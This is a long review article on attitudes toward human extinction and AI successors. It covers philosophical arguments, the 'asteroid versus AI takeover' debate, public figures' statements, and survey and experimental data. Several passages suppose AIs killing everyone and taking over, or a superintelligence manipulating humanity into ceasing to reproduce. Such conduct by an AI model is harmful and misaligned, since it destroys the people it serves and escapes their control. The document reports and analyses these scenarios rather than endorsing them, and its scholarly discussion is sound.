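# How people value humanity's continuation compared with that of AI successors

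## What is being compared, and why it is disputed

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species, whether or not anything succeeds it. In the scenarios writers have usually imagined, such as plague or nuclear war, nothing does. Advanced artificial intelligence has raised the possibility that humans could die out or step aside while machines carry on civilisation. A few prominent researchers and technologists say they could accept that. Others regard it as a disaster whatever the machines achieve, and philosophers have joined the debate because it depends on what the world would lose.

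There is also the factual question of how much people in general care whether humanity continues, and whether they would be content with AI successors instead. Pollsters have asked about this, psychologists have run experiments, and economists can look at what people save, bequeath and give away. Few of these researchers compare human and AI successors directly, so much of the answer has to be inferred.

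AI successors are artificial systems that take over running or populating the world after humans. Posthuman descendants are beings that come from humans, by enhancement or by uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), and that differ greatly from people today. There is no sharp line between the two, because a family that replaced one faculty after another with machinery would end up similar to a machine built from scratch. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and a system could run a planet without it.

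A stated preference is what people say they value or would choose, while a revealed preference is what their actual choices, such as spending and saving, imply they value. Someone may tell a pollster that extinction would be the worst thing imaginable but never spend any money on preventing it. Her answer may not reflect what she values, or she may only think that her money would change nothing. Both kinds of preference tell us what people want, but neither settles whether succession would be right.

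### Extinction with and without heirs

People who agree that we should avoid human extinction may mean different things by it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) collects definitions under which a machine could kill every person on Earth without causing human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person). The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Torres observes that if the machine met those conditions, its killing everyone would be closer to genocide than to extinction.

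The narrow definition, on which extinction means the end of Homo sapiens, avoids this confusion and leaves open whether anyone comes after. When a pollster asks only about "human extinction", respondents have to imagine what follows, and most presumably picture an empty planet.

Torres draws a further line between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, that is the whole of the matter, and a species that ended because everybody freely chose to have no children would have suffered no misfortune. Further-loss views add something for the condition itself. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw no obvious wrong in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek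 Parfit, whose comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction made this view famous, put most of the badness of extinction in the loss of everything that would have followed. (Pro-extinctionists, a small third camp, think an empty world would be better than the present one.)

Successors make no difference to how bad human extinction would be on an equivalence view, but on a further-loss view they might make up for some or all of the further loss. The argument about AI starts from that possibility.

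### The asteroid and the takeover

Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, often argue for slowing AI development in two steps. The first is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, while delaying technology only postpones that value slightly, so even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth years of waiting. The second is that AI poses such a risk, and slower development would reduce it. The first step relies on very large estimates of how many people could exist in the future. Torres cites an estimate of at least 10^58 digital people, living in computer simulations across the universe, compared with about 8 billion people alive now.

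In 2025, an argument from inside the movement challenged the link between the two steps by comparing two catastrophes. In the first, an asteroid kills everyone, no civilisation follows, and all those future lives are lost. In the second, AIs kill everyone and take over. The same 8 billion people die, which is a horror in either case, but a civilisation remains that could spread through the galaxy and fill it with minds. A utilitarian, who counts well-being no matter whose it is, has no reason to treat the two events alike unless the AIs' lives are worth little. Anyone who ranks them alike therefore needs an extra premise, which, according to the argument, is in practice usually an unspoken preference for the human species as a category. The 10^58 figure lends the argument some support because the people it counts are digital, so anyone who includes them already accepts that a life need not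 be biological to count.

The argument also relies on a comparison with ordinary death. Every generation dies out, and new people replace it. If we can accept that, why is replacement by machines so much worse?

The argument leaves room for a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for instance on the ground that AIs will feel nothing or will cause immense suffering. The complaint is that effective altruists rarely make that case in detail, and that many of them accept functionalism, the theory that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which suggests that AIs could be conscious. Two other claims support the argument. One is that people's spending shows little concern for the species, and the other is that, as the economist Chad Jones has pointed out, delay deprives people now alive of the medicine that AI might bring them.

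One of the critics' three replies was that AIs may not be sentient, or may not have preferences that matter morally. Even a thermostat has a goal of sorts, and a plant grows towards the light. The response was that economic pressure will push AIs to become agents with complex preferences, and that most warnings about AI already assume this. That is true, but an AI may have preferences in this functional sense without feeling anything, and whether they would then matter morally is an open question in philosophy.

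Another reply was that humans care about many things besides pleasant experience, and a world that AIs ran for their own purposes would probably contain less of what humans care about. Children disagree with their parents too, but they share most of their parents' values because they share genes and a culture. The counterargument was that future AIs will not be arbitrary minds either, because developers train them on human material, though both sides were guessing at the aims of systems that do not exist.

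Some critics admitted that they value a human civilisation above an AI civilisation that killed everybody, and they see nothing wrong with that. The reply was that this preference is permissible but is not part of impartial utilitarianism. That seems right, but most people are not impartial utilitarians, and for them the open question is how strong the preference is.

Let H be the value of the lost human future, p the chance that the members of an AI civilisation are sentient, and A the value of that civilisation if they are. Assume it has no value if they are not. Setting aside the deaths of people now alive, the loss from the asteroid is H and the loss from the takeover is H − pA. These are about equal only if pA is close to zero, so the original argument is correct that ranking the two events alike requires a further premise. But for someone who thinks sentience is 50% likely and would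 otherwise value the two civilisations equally, the takeover still loses half of H, which is an astronomical amount. The case for caution therefore does not depend on fondness for the human species. It fails only for someone who expects an AI future to be about as good as a human one, or better, even after discounting for the chance that the AIs are not sentient.

### Who has taken sides in public

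Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, is the best-documented supporter of succession. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that it is inevitable: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. Someone could accept this prediction and despair, but *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, recommends meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In the interview, he said that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring or as strangers, conceded that some outcomes would be bad, and said that change should be voluntary. He also grouped succession to AI with succession to "augmented humans", though other people may judge the two very differently.

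The record of Google co-founder Larry Page's views is second-hand. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Elon Musk testified in court in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had an interest in how its founding was explained. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page, at Musk's birthday party in 2015, described digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. That is a milder view, since someone can want digital life to come next without being indifferent to humans being wiped out. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) reports that Musk's own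 reply began "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has said that building machines that pursue their own wants is playing dice with humanity's future, and that he would make it a crime. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known the arguments about AI risk for years but did not take them seriously until he began to think about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. Futurism quotes him calling the people who would be happy to see machines replace humanity "a fringe", but one that can have a lot of power. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) disputes that description, citing a New York symposium on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their attendance is weak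 evidence of how common the view is in the industry, and no evidence of how common it is among the public.

### Five things the preference may consist of

Bengio's concern for his grandchild and Parfit's concern about losing humanity's future are different reasons for wanting humans to continue. At least five such reasons are worth distinguishing, because answers to a single survey question can reflect all of them.

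People may want those now alive not to die. Nearly everyone shares this wish, but it is strictly separate from concern for the species, since it would be just as strong if another eight billion people lived safely on Mars.

People may want their own family line to continue. A family line can end even if humanity thrives, and Bengio's account of his change of mind suggests that this wish can move someone who was unmoved by the general argument.

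People may want the species and its culture to last. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to persist. Scheffler lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would disappear with us. The species and its culture usually last together, but one could survive without the other. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he did not mind if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building artificial heirs in case some slow disaster overtakes us. They see some worth in preserving human knowledge and skills even in successors that are not conscious.

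People may instead want future minds to live well, whatever they are made of. Dan Faggella, who organised the symposium, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. Someone who cares only about consciousness should let a better carrier replace humanity as soon as one exists.

Doubt that AIs feel anything is a belief about machines, whereas the other reasons for favoring humanity are preferences. This doubt can make someone with no attachment to the human species seem devoted to it. It also differs from substrate preference, which means giving a being less moral weight only because it is artificial rather than biological. Suppose two respondents reject a world of AIs, one because she thinks the AIs would have no experiences and the other because he wouldn't care if they did. Both give the same survey answer, but convincing evidence of machine sentience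 would change only hers.

In this division, the worry that AIs will not share human values falls partly under culture, when people fear that no one will cherish what they do, and partly under welfare, when they fear that the AIs will treat other minds badly or build miserable lives for themselves.

### Four cases

Applied to four ways in which the human era might end, the five parts give different verdicts.

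| | Living people | Family line | Species and culture | Future minds | Doubt about AI feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid ends civilisation | die | ends | both end | none exist | irrelevant |
| Violent AI takeover | die | ends | species ends; some culture may remain in the AIs | depends on the AIs | decides whether there are any minds to count |
| Peaceful handover to sentient AIs after people stop having children | live out their lives | ends by choice | species ends; culture may pass on | live well, if the AIs do | absent, if one accepts that the AIs are sentient |
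| Gradual change into enhanced descendants | live on | continues | culture continues; species changes by degrees | live well, if the descendants do | small, until people upload themselves |

An asteroid that wipes out humanity is bad for every reason people might have to dread extinction, so asking about it alone does little to show which reasons matter to them. It differs from the AI takeover only in what remains afterwards, so comparing the two isolates people's concern for future minds, along with any consolation they find in a culture that outlasts them. Respondents who see no difference between the two events may care about the human species in particular or may doubt that machines feel, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

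In the peaceful handover, nobody is killed. Someone who objected to the takeover only on behalf of the living should therefore have no complaint, and anyone who still objects must be moved by family, by the species, or by a refusal to believe that the AIs have inner lives. In practice, the handover might still harm people. Torres discusses how wretched the last generation might be, knowing that nothing comes after them, although the prospect of AI successors might soften that. Consent is also hard to judge. Torres imagines a superintelligence with superhuman powers of persuasion that convinces everyone to stop having children, after which the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist has no objection if the arguments were good, but many people would want to know more about how the machine persuaded everyone.

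Gradual change preserves more of humanity than the other cases, but whether it counts as extinction is less settled. If no Homo sapiens remain at the end, the species has gone extinct on the narrow definition, even though no one died from the change and every parent had the children they wanted. Vox points out that the species has always been changing, and that farming altered the human jaw. But a change that is gradual for the species can still leave individuals behind. One biologist at the symposium wanted AI to direct the merger of humans with machines and expected only a select group to make the transition. Depending on what happens to everyone else and their children in the meantime, this case could come to resemble the takeover. If a survey item about "enhanced descendants" doesn't say who gets to have them, respondents could be judging either a future in which everyone can make the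 transition or one in which only some people can.

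## Surveys on how bad human extinction would be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five studies of ordinary people in the United States and China. They asked whether human extinction would be bad, how likely it is and how high a priority preventing it should be. They asked about AI only as a possible cause of extinction, not as something that might continue after it.

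| Study | Date | Participants | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | July 2022 | 185 in the US | Survey on badness, likelihood and spending |
| 1b | February 2023 | 143 in China | Survey on badness and likelihood |
| 2 | March 2024 | 251 in the US | Survey on badness, with a ranking of eight issues |
| 3 | January 2023 | 1,000 in the US | Experiment: thinking about one city first |
| 4 | March 2023 | 568 in the US | Experiment: a lesson in expected value |

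The participants came from paid online panels, which are not representative of either country's population. The three surveys were also small, so chance alone could shift their percentages by six to eight points.

### Bad, good or neither

In the three surveys, participants said whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, good or neither.

| | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
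| US, 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

Respondents in the two countries gave nearly the same answers. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of an earlier American sample chose "bad" when the only options were "bad" and "not bad". The middle option probably attracts some people who would otherwise choose "bad".

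The answer "neither" is hard to interpret. One person might think an empty world is no misfortune because nobody is there to suffer from it, while another might not care about anything that happens after her own death. Some of these answers were also not very firm. In the 2024 survey, the same people then rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). The average was 5.56, and 73.7% chose a number above the midpoint. Only 66.1% had just called extinction bad, so at least 7% of the sample rated it above the midpoint without having called it bad.

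Participants in the first American survey also rated reasons why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that it would wipe out all human progress, that it would fail our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would be in pain. A peaceful handover to AI successors would remove the last reason and might weaken the first. Whether it would fail our duty to future generations depends on whether machines count as our descendants.

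Most participants assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering, though they split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. This fits the causes Americans consider most likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

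As with the asteroid, calling such an event bad does not show which loss a person has in mind. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still thought the painless one was bad, so suffering isn't their only objection. Because a painless catastrophe can still kill everybody, their answers don't show whether they object to the deaths, the lost future, or both.

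The 2024 survey clearly defined extinction as "no human being will ever live anymore". Respondents can interpret vaguer wording in very different ways. Matthew Billet, a social psychologist who studies beliefs about the apocalypse, told DW that when people talk about the end of the world, some mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that could end in utopia.

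### First on its own, sixth in a list

In the 2022 American survey, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought the world currently spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11%. World income is above $100 trillion a year, so 11% is more than $11 trillion. The averages were higher, at 7.3% and 23.1%, because some people named very large shares. Participants named a percentage without being asked what the world should give up to pay for it, whereas economists' estimates of justified spending rest on explicit calculations.

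In the 2024 survey, a new group ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritise them, with 1 as the most important.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
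| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction came sixth by average rank, but people disagreed a lot about where to place it. The standard deviation of its ranks, a measure of spread, was 2.73, the highest of the eight. It would have been about 2.3 if people had placed extinction in every position equally often, so the answers must have bunched towards the two ends of the list, with some people putting extinction at or near the top and more putting it at or near the bottom.

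Most people in one survey agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority, while people in another ranked it sixth. The two groups were different people, surveyed 20 months apart, but the format of the question is a more likely explanation. People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, and when it mentions no competing priority, "the very highest priority" can just mean "very important". A ranking makes them compare extinction with healthcare and poverty. It is therefore the better guide to what they would sacrifice, though a poor guide to how bad they think extinction would be. Better healthcare would help people they know, and fairly soon, while work on extinction changes the odds of something that will probably not happen in their lifetimes anyway. Someone can therefore put healthcare first and still believe that extinction would be far worse than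 poor healthcare.

Surveys that directly compare extinction prevention with other causes give conflicting results, and the wording and order of the questions can change which side people favour. In Studies 3 and 4, participants chose between reducing extinction risks and addressing issues such as healthcare, education and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction prevention). The control group's average was +0.54 in Study 3 and −0.68 in Study 4, two months later. Like Study 3, the 2019 study found a lean towards extinction prevention when it asked about funding for that or for areas such as education and health care. Unlike participants in Study 3, those in Study 4 had estimated the chance of extinction just before they chose, and the low numbers many of them gave may have made the problem seem less urgent.

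Few respondents said that nothing can be done about extinction, although that belief might also lead some people to rank it low. Asked whether humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk at least slightly, 92.4% said yes. In Study 4, which asked whether society could reduce it "meaningfully", 66.9% leaned towards agreement. On a seven-point scale of ability to make a difference, governments averaged 5.78 and ordinary citizens 3.04. Still, a person can believe that some action would help and doubt that anyone will find it. Religion may matter too. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, Billet's research found less support for preventive measures among people who believe that divine forces control the apocalypse, though they may care about humanity as much as anyone.

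### How likely is likely enough

Coleman and colleagues tested whether people think extinction would be terrible but too unlikely to be the top priority. They asked participants for the probability of extinction within about a century, and how high that probability would have to be for preventing extinction to become the very highest priority.

In the 2022 survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%, and their median threshold for making its prevention the top priority was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%, but neither difference between the countries was statistically significant. The threshold was higher than the person's own estimate for 71.4% of the Americans and 64.3% of the Chinese, so most people in both countries did not think extinction was likely enough for preventing it to be the top priority.

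This makes the agreement with "very highest priority" look even weaker, because the same Americans answered both questions. If 62.7% agreed with the statement and 71.4% set a threshold above their own estimate, at least 34% must have said both that preventing extinction should be the top priority and that extinction was not likely enough for that.

Expected-value reasoning multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. If the most serious rival problem is certain to do harm and is as easy to solve as extinction risk, someone who would put extinction first only above a 30% probability is treating it as only about three times as bad as the rival problem. A 1% threshold would imply that extinction is 100 times as bad. It seems unlikely that many participants believe the end of humanity is only three times as bad as, say, poor healthcare. They more likely used 30% to mean "a serious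 possibility", without working out what it implied.

The probability estimates are also unreliable. The 5% median is close to the 6% from a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, but the average among the same Americans was 20.1%, because a minority gave very high figures. Earlier surveys varied much more. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a review of such polling, cites studies from 2017 in which the median estimate for the next 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. It also cites a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries, 24% of whom put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. The gap between estimate and threshold is more reliable, because a majority showed it in all four samples that answered both questions.

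### Two attempts to change people's priorities

If people rank extinction low because their thresholds are high, lowering the thresholds should raise its rank. Study 3 tested this with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The other half answered only the question about the world. Thinking about a city first was meant to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp.

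It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, and the share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%. But the new median was still far higher than scaling by the number of lives would give. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so with that scaling, even someone who demanded certainty before putting the city first would need only a 0.0125% chance of extinction.

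Starting with the city made little difference to people's priorities. On the scale from −3 to +3, the average was +0.54 for those who answered only about the world and +0.64 for those who started with the city, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that people do not set their priorities by comparing a probability with a threshold.

That may be true, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Starting with the city moved only about an eighth of the participants across their own thresholds. Even if all of them had then shifted a full point towards extinction prevention, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The experiment does show that halving the typical threshold has no large effect on the average priority.

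In Study 4, one group of participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. One exercise involved a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared. Most participants learned the method, with 85.4% getting at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the group to apply it to the questions about extinction.

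The lesson barely changed the median threshold, which was 20% compared with 22% in the untrained group. Unexpectedly, it lowered the median estimate of how likely extinction was to 5%, compared with 12% without the lesson, perhaps because practice with probabilities made people more careful about naming large ones. As a result, the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate was higher with the lesson, at 77.0% compared with 60.9%. Priorities again barely differed, at −0.69 and −0.68.

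The priority participants gave to preventing extinction did not rise with a lower threshold or fall with a lower estimate of its likelihood. The researchers favor the explanation that these priorities are relatively fixed, and that asking people to reason from their other beliefs does little to change them. They also suggest that the trained participants may not have known how to apply the method they learned on volcanoes to extinction, or that people were already reasoning in roughly this way. Another possibility is that many people, as a matter of principle, put those who are suffering now ahead of those who might be lost later, in which case changing the percentages would not change their priorities.

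### Extinction by AI in recent polls

Polls about AI show the same gap between questions asked alone and questions that make people compare. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% said AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue.

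On these figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both percentages imprecise, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely to call AI a top issue. Still, the headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter can fear extinction and choose the cost of living because it affects her this month or because she thinks her vote can affect prices.

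People rate AI as much more pressing when a question leaves other issues out. In a Fox News poll, nearly eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found that 96% of 89 people agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but they had just attended a Harvard event about a book, co-written by Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A national poll had found 70% agreement in 2023. By contrast, when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 voters to name the most important political issue in their own words, about a third said the economy, and AI did not get its own category in the results. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third put AI development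 among their top concerns for the next five years.

Other recent polls measure how likely or how worrying people find an AI catastrophe. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total of 63% is far above The Argument's 27%, but this does not show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because people who see a moderate risk may not think the outcome likely.

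Questions about concern are even harder to interpret, since a person may be unconcerned because she thinks extinction will not happen or because she would not mind if it did. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%. It is much more likely that liberals changed their minds about AI than that they came to value humanity so much more in three years.

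Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Many of those concerned may therefore be imagining human misuse of AI rather than machines that take over the world.

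The same poll did present a tradeoff, and 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Some of that support may not reflect a willingness to give something up for safety, because the 53% who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives may not see slower development as a sacrifice.

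## Experiments on why people think extinction is bad

About two-thirds of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed called human extinction bad, but their answers don't show whether they had in mind the deaths, the lost future, or both. A comparison that Derek Parfit published in 1984 separates the two. He imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before, and asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or between the last two.

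Someone who cares mainly about the deaths should judge the first step to be the greater one, because it accounts for 99% of them. Someone who cares mainly about the future should choose the final step, because the survivors of near-extinction could rebuild civilisation. A person who chooses the final step regards extinction as uniquely bad. Parfit did, but he expected most people to disagree.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports the first test of that prediction. The researchers replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and left the cause of the catastrophe open. They also lowered the death toll of near-extinction from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. With 8 billion people alive, near-extinction would then kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more.

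Let H again be the value of the lost human future, D the badness of killing everyone alive, and r the chance that humanity recovers after losing 80% of its members. The badness of near-extinction is 0.8D + (1 − r)H, and that of extinction is D + H. The final step, from near-extinction to extinction, therefore adds 0.2D + rH, which exceeds the first step only if (2r − 1)H is greater than 0.6D. If recovery is certain, a person finds extinction uniquely bad when the lost future matters more than 60% as much as the deaths. If the chance of recovery is 50% or less, she never does, however much she values the future, because near-extinction already loses at least half of that value on average. Someone who judges the first step worse may therefore still care a great deal about what comes later.

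### Zebras, sterilisation and utopia

The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the three outcomes. The control version only listed them. In the animals version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less strongly for these victims, and chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect humans. In the sterilisation version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children.

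The other two versions drew attention to the future. The salience version added a short reminder to consider long-term consequences: humanity might recover from a catastrophe that left survivors and go on to have a long future, but it could not recover from extinction. In the utopia version, humanity survives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. This happens even if humanity nearly goes extinct, once its population has recovered. If humanity does go extinct, no human ever lives again and all human knowledge and culture disappear.

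Participants first ranked the outcomes. Only those who put no catastrophe first and the 100% outcome last then said which step was greater. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many of those who answered the question about the steps found extinction uniquely bad.

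| Version | UK | US | Oxford students | Devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 of 213 (23.5%) | 27 of 144 (18.8%) | 24 of 65 (36.9%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| Animals | 98 of 221 (44.3%) | 55 of 159 (34.6%) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 97 of 208 (46.6%) | 44 of 153 (28.8%) | – | – |
| Salience | 97 of 193 (50.3%) | 58 of 147 (39.5%) | – | – |
| Utopia | 165 of 215 (76.7%) | 105 of 157 (66.9%) | 63 of 82 (76.8%) | 35 of 37 (94.6%) |

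Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Without prompting, fewer than one in four people in the British and American samples did. These figures exclude anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, for example because they thought a quick end for everyone would be kinder than life after the catastrophe. In the Oxford control group, 34 of 99 students were excluded for this reason.

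The zebra result fits the researchers' main explanation, which is that people focus on the victims, and near-extinction has almost as many victims as extinction. When people care less about the victims, more of them notice the loss of the species. Another possible reason is that decades of conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals as species, which they rarely do with themselves. Even with zebras, most participants in both countries thought that losing the first 80% was the greater step.

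The sterilisation version matters most for the question of succession because it ends humanity without killing anyone. In Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States it raised the share by ten percentage points, a difference from the control group that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). With about 150 people in each American group, it is hard to tell whether Americans respond less to this version or the smaller rise was due to chance. The pooled evidence favours some effect, but probably a smaller one than the British figure suggests.

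More than half of the participants in both countries chose the first step even though nobody died in it. That step still harms people now alive, because it sterilises 80% of them and many want children. Participants were comparing two steps within one story, and the lost future made up more of the total harm when nobody was killed. A higher share therefore does not mean that they considered sterilising everyone worse than killing everyone.

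### From 50 of 213 to 165 of 215

The utopia version had the largest effect. Of the 257 people in Britain who read the control version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and 50 of those judged the final step greater. Of the 248 who read the utopia version, 215 gave the expected ranking, and 165 of those judged the final step greater. The share was 53 percentage points higher with the utopia version, give or take about eight. Excluding people who gave other rankings does not explain the gap, because the shares among everyone who read each version were 19% and 67%. Since people were randomly assigned to the versions, the difference in wording must have caused the difference in answers.

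It is harder to say which part of the utopia version's wording raised the share. That version promised a long and wonderful future, but it also guaranteed recovery from near-extinction and mentioned the loss of knowledge and culture. In the notation above, it raised r as well as H. The salience version raised the share by less, and the researchers infer from this gap that people care about the quality of the future as well as its length. They are probably right, since in a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. But the salience version said only that recovery was possible, so some of the gap may come from the utopia version's guarantee.

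The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, raised a different worry in an informal assessment. It compared the utopia version to leading a witness, since participants could easily guess which answer the text favoured. This objection has some force, though nearly a quarter of the British readers did not give that answer. Testing a version that described the victims' suffering as vividly as the utopia would show how far people's answers follow the emphasis of the text. The Unjournal also doubted that samples from an online panel represent the British or American public.

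Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even in the control version, and describing a utopia made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for joining the cause. People may also learn it after joining, since the researchers recruited participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where Parfit's argument is familiar.

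In both general samples, participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers think careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view. But people who are good with numbers also tend to do better on the test, and comparing one difference with another is slightly awkward, so part of the correlation may exist because higher scorers were more likely to understand the question.

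We can't tell from the contrast whose future people wanted to save. In the utopia version, extinction destroys the species, its culture and a vast number of happy lives, so a participant who cared about only one of these could give the same answer as someone who cared about all three. No independent team seems to have replicated the study, but the pattern recurred across the researchers' own samples, so a fluke is unlikely.

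### Whether more happy people make a better world

The value of a lost future depends partly on whether it is good for additional happy people to exist. Many philosophers have thought that it isn't. Jan Narveson summarized the view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, extinction doesn't deprive people of anything by preventing their birth. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary Americans share this view, and reported the results in *Population ethical intuitions*.

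In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world with a million inhabitants whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated how adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person would change that world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy person, so participants considered the happy life about as good as the unhappy one was bad.

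Another experiment, with 369 people, varied the world's initial population. Participants rated adding a happy person 5.64 when the world had been empty and 4.74 when it already held 10 billion people. On average, they rejected Narveson's neutrality, most clearly for an empty world, which is what extinction without successors would leave.

Participants also weighed suffering more heavily than happiness when they judged a whole population. They said what percentage of its members would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured, the average answer was 76%. That could be because torture is more intense than love, so in a later version the researchers described mild happiness and mild suffering of exactly equal intensity, and only participants who accepted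 that the two were equal could continue. The average fell to 62%, which still requires about one and a half happy people for each unhappy one. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, so a large minority gave suffering little or no extra weight.

Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, relays an objection to this result from the economist Stijn Bruers. The researchers asked when a world would become positive overall, but not when it would become negative. If people required 60% happiness to call a world positive and 60% suffering to call it negative, they would treat happiness and suffering symmetrically, with a neutral zone in between. That would also remove the apparent conflict with the experiments on adding one person.

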